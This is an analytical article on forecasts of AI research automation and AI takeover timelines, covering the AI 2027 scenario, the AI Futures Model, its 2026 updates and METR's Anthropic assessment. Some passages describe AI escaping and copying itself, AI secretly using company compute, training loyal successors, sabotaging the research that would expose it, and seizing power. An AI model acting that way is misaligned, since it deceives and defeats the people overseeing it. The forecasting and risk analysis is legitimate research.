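| Source | Date | Exact target | Number |
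|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, to Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, if development doesn't slow | About 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo, to Patel | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion giving AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil, to Patel | November 2026 | The same | About 20% |
| Erdil, to Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Cotra | Early 2026 | Self-sufficient AI by the end of 2026 | 2.5% |
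| Cotra | Early 2026 | AI outside all human control that the US military couldn't defeat, by the end of 2026 | 0.5% |
| Christiano, to Patel | November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, in Wells | November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, if development is as fast as possible | About 50% |
| Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover, no deadline | 22% |
| Christiano | 2023 | Takeover by AI that humans build, with no effort to avoid it | 50% |
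| Hubinger, in Axios | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |
| Hinton, in Axios | Before September 2026 | AI causes human extinction, no deadline | 10–20% |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Inability to control AI causes the same, no deadline | Median 10% |
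| Persuasion tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Persuasion tournament, AI experts | 2022 | The same | Median 3% |
| Freitas-Groff | 2023 | AGI causes human extinction by 2070 | 0.01–17% |
| Freitas-Groff | 2023 | Share of humanity's present resources that AGI controls | 5–60% |

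## Forecasts built from models of AI progress

Christiano, Hubinger and the survey respondents mostly gave numbers that seemed right to them. Other forecasters calculate a date in two steps. They first use trends in test results, computing power or researchers' productivity to forecast when AI will be able to do AI research without people. They then add the time AI would need after that to become able to overpower humanity. They have a good deal of data for the first step but very little for the second.

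The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that Kokotajlo leads. The group has published a scenario, a mathematical model and several updates, and has moved its forecast dates by years, both earlier and later.

### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its researchers improve their algorithms 50 percent faster than they could without AI. In January 2027 a new system, Agent-2, triples the pace, and China steals it in February. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best humans at building and running experiments, but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at choosing which experiments to run ("research taste"). If Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to break into servers, copy itself and avoid detection.

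"AI 2027" describes a scenario in which each AI system helps to build a better one, and by the end of 2027 AI is better than every human at every task. Kokotajlo and his coauthors called this pace roughly their median guess for that year, but thought progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower.

The year 2027, often quoted as the group's prediction for AGI, was the one they considered most likely, but their medians were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, says its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The most likely year can be well before the median because AGI could arrive decades after that year but not decades before it.

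The scenario has two endings, and AI takes over in the one called "race". Humans lose control around the end of 2027, when OpenBrain's AI has designed a successor that serves the AI's own goals and officials have come to rely on that successor's advice. AI gains the physical means to overpower people during 2028 and 2029, when the American and Chinese governments let it direct the building of robots, factories and weapons because each fears falling behind the other. AI kills almost everyone in 2030. By Kokotajlo's definition, the point of no return therefore comes before AI has enough hard power to win a war.

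The story depends on several assumptions to reach that point. Automated research has to keep speeding up even though computing power grows much more slowly. Skill at AI research has to lead quickly to skill at politics, engineering and war. OpenBrain has to fail to align its systems and then keep using them despite warning signs. Two governments have to put AI in charge of armies and industry within about two years. Only the first two assumptions are about capability. If the last one failed, the same superintelligence would have to find another way to get physical power, which might take much longer.

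### How long is the lag?

Greenblatt's estimates for the first step were more cautious. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave about a 25 percent chance that AI would be able to automate most of an AI company's research within four years, and about 50 percent within eight. He was forecasting when the capability would exist, whether or not companies used it. His evidence was that models could do software tasks that took a person about an hour and a half, and that this length had been doubling roughly every six months.

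Greenblatt expected takeover to become plausible fairly soon after automation, by one of several routes:

- AI that does a company's research might secretly use its computers for its own purposes and train later models to be loyal to it.
- Much more capable AI might invent technology, such as tiny machines, that gave it military power directly.
- The United States and China might each build a robot army to compete with the other, and the robots might then seize control together.
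- AI might behave well and sabotage only the research that would expose it, while people gave it everything it needed.

The first route could begin within weeks, while the third needs years of manufacturing. Greenblatt also said that people disagree widely about how much intellectual work helps with a takeover when physical constraints limit it. He therefore had no single lag to add.

An author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI takeover, responded to *AI 2027* by giving 2028 as the most likely year for humanity to lose control of the Earth, only slightly later than in the scenario. The author expected more confusion, weaker security and closer competition between companies than the scenario depicts, and thought that events such as a war over Taiwan could slow progress more than any lucky breakthrough could speed it up.

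Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives a much wider range on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He puts the gap between AGI and superintelligence at anywhere from under two years to over fifty. He also estimates the gap between AGI and a point of no return, when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. This definition is closer to a capability threshold than Kokotajlo's. Alexander gives a 25 percent chance that this point comes within three years of AGI, 50 percent within ten and 75 percent within fifty. He calls the estimate a hand-wavy combination of his other numbers.

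If, for example, AI research became fully automated at the start of 2028, the date when AI could overpower humanity would depend entirely on the lag between the two milestones.

| Lag | AI could overpower humanity |
|---|---|
| 1 year, roughly as in *AI 2027* | 2029 |
| 3 years | 2031 |
| 10 years | 2038 |
| 50 years | 2078 |

The last three lags come from Alexander, who measures them from when AI can do 90 percent of knowledge work, which might be later than when AI research is automated. Moving the automation date by a year moves every date in the table by a year, but switching from the shortest lag to the longest moves the takeover date by 49 years. People who agree on when automation will happen can therefore still disagree by decades about when takeover would happen.

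Adding a median lag to a median automation date can also give the wrong median. In the next table, the three automation dates are equally likely, and so are the three lags.

| Automation | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 4 years | Lag of 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028 | 2031 | 2042 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2033 | 2044 |
| 2035 | 2036 | 2039 | 2050 |

The median automation date is 2029 and the median lag is four years, which add up to 2033. But if the lag doesn't depend on the automation date, the median of the nine resulting dates is 2036, because the long lags are so much longer than the short ones. If early automation always came with a short lag and late automation with a long one, the median would be 2033. Later automation could also come with a shorter lag, since there may already be more robots for AI to use by then.

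### How the AI Futures Model works

At the end of December 2025 the group published the AI Futures Model, which simulates the first step and part of the second. It starts from forecasts of the leading AI company's computing power and number of researchers, which determine how quickly the company improves its software. Computing power and software together give "effective compute", the amount of training compute that would produce an equally capable model without the software improvements.

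As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the company's coding and develops better research taste. Both speed up the work on software, which raises effective compute again. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, and experiments still need computers. Whether progress explodes or levels off depends on whether the feedback is stronger than these constraints.

The model has several milestones along the way:

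- With an automated coder, an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- With a superhuman AI researcher, it would rather rely only on AI than employ the best human researchers without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at those tasks.

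None of these milestones concerns power over people. The model doesn't give a date for takeover capacity, so anyone who wants one has to add assumptions about robots, weapons and human defences.

At first the group used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The new forecasting model's date for full coding automation was about three years later than that of the model behind *AI 2027*. By then Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

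### Three updates in 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and METR had improved its measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the time horizon he required of an automated coder, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one.

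That last change was a judgement about what coding requires. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, that makes the forecast date about six months earlier, even with no new evidence about how fast AI is improving.

Time horizons also depend on the tasks used to measure them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected them to be only about four times longer. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work, horizons seem to be a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. A forecaster could therefore get very different dates from the same model by choosing different tasks.

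Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods in August. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest form, the excess over no speed-up doubles at a steady rate. If *u* is the present uplift, *U* is the uplift that an automated coder would provide and *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

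*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | September 2027 |
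| Present uplift is 1.04, his approximate lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Requirement is 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |

The forecasts depend most on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. The figure of 4 comes from a survey in which employees estimated their own speed-up. The figure of 1.04 comes from a METR study, but METR thought this figure was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A constant overestimate by employees would affect the starting point more than the trend, but they might also have become more enthusiastic over time, which could inflate the trend.

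All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Halstead thought the model's forecasts were overconfident. He lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent, and the chance by 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 percent.

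The August update also made the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this, although the project's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention.

### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is the best available measurement of whether AI is speeding up AI research. It used internal company data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with staff.

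METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends a good deal on how the researchers analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the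 next year.

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall findings. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low.

### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's figures to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whereas in August they had thought it was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed.

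A 1.7-fold gain in overall progress is much harder to achieve than the same gain in each employee's productivity, because part of the progress comes from growth in computing power, which faster coding doesn't speed up.

In August Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

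| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels that Anthropic reports for its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

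The full model gives the earliest date because it includes the feedback from further automation. Its median moved later when the forecasters also required its runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

Most of these methods rely on data from one company, so they are only partly independent. The estimate of 1.7 is also subject to the uncertainty in METR's estimate. One way to get roughly 1.7 is to calculate 2^0.8, which attributes 80 percent of a doubling to AI in proportional terms. The same calculation with METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers gives only 1.3.

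Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the model's probability of so large a speed-up by November had been below 4 percent, which was a reason for caution. When a measurement is that surprising, either the model or the measurement is probably wrong, and a forecaster should usually give some weight to both possibilities. Lifland and his colleagues looked for mistakes in the model and reached no strong conclusions, but they published quickly because they considered the subject urgent.

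The forecasts since *AI 2027* have moved in both directions.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Most likely year 2027, medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 model | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 |
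| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

### Six weeks that buy two or three days

Forecasters can also use the model to estimate what a slowdown would achieve. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that, in the forecasting model, this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true delay would be slightly longer.

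The effect is so small because staff and AI can keep finding better methods during the delay, then use them to train the postponed model.

Requiring a company to wait before using a new model for capabilities research directly slows the feedback, because the company has to keep using an older model. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. If it did so throughout the period of rapid progress, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two weeks later and top-expert-dominating AI about four weeks later. Amodei also proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, Lifland expects it would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and top-expert-dominating AI by three and a half to five months.

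These estimates depend on the same uncertain feedback as the dates. If AI contributes less to research than METR thinks, keeping new models out of research would delay progress less. The estimates are still useful for comparing policies, because an error in the overall pace affects every policy.

### Do the models assume what they conclude?

Some critics of the model behind *AI 2027* said that it mostly turned its authors' beliefs into equations. It would give a reader who didn't already expect an intelligence explosion little reason to expect one. The criticism is largely right about the later milestones, where there are no data to correct a bad assumption. But equations make it easier to find out which assumption someone rejects, and they produce predictions that can be proven wrong.

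*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. At that pace, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Critics replied that the 65 percent mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up of research, which drives the whole scenario, was at only 17 percent of its predicted level.

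That was a strong objection at the time, and the group later conceded that it had overestimated the speed-up at the start of the scenario. METR's report has since weakened the objection considerably. AI companies' revenue was also behind the scenario in February, but it too is now ahead.

Another objection is that a shortage of computers would stop an intelligence explosion, since AI researchers need to run experiments just as humans do. The wiki page *ai 2027* quotes Alexander's explanation of the scenario's answer, which is that better researchers use computers more efficiently. About half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms improved ten times as fast, overall progress would still be five times as fast. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if algorithms could improve ten times as fast without more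 computers for experiments, which is the point in dispute.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that more computing power for experiments may explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. In 2025 Greenblatt guessed that OpenAI used about half its computing power for experiments and a quarter for large training runs. If Tadepalli is right, progress has still doubled in speed, but AI's contribution is smaller and the feedback is weaker. Forecasts that extend the recent trend would hardly change, but the full model's date of February 2027 would be much too early.

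Tadepalli's other objection concerns the second step. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI research could be automated soon, but they think progress in other fields will then have to wait for data that AI can't produce by itself. METR's evidence is only about automating AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds.

That bottleneck could matter even more for a takeover than for most jobs, because AI can't practise overthrowing governments millions of times and check the results, as it can with programming. However, AI might be able to take over without matching the best experts in every field.
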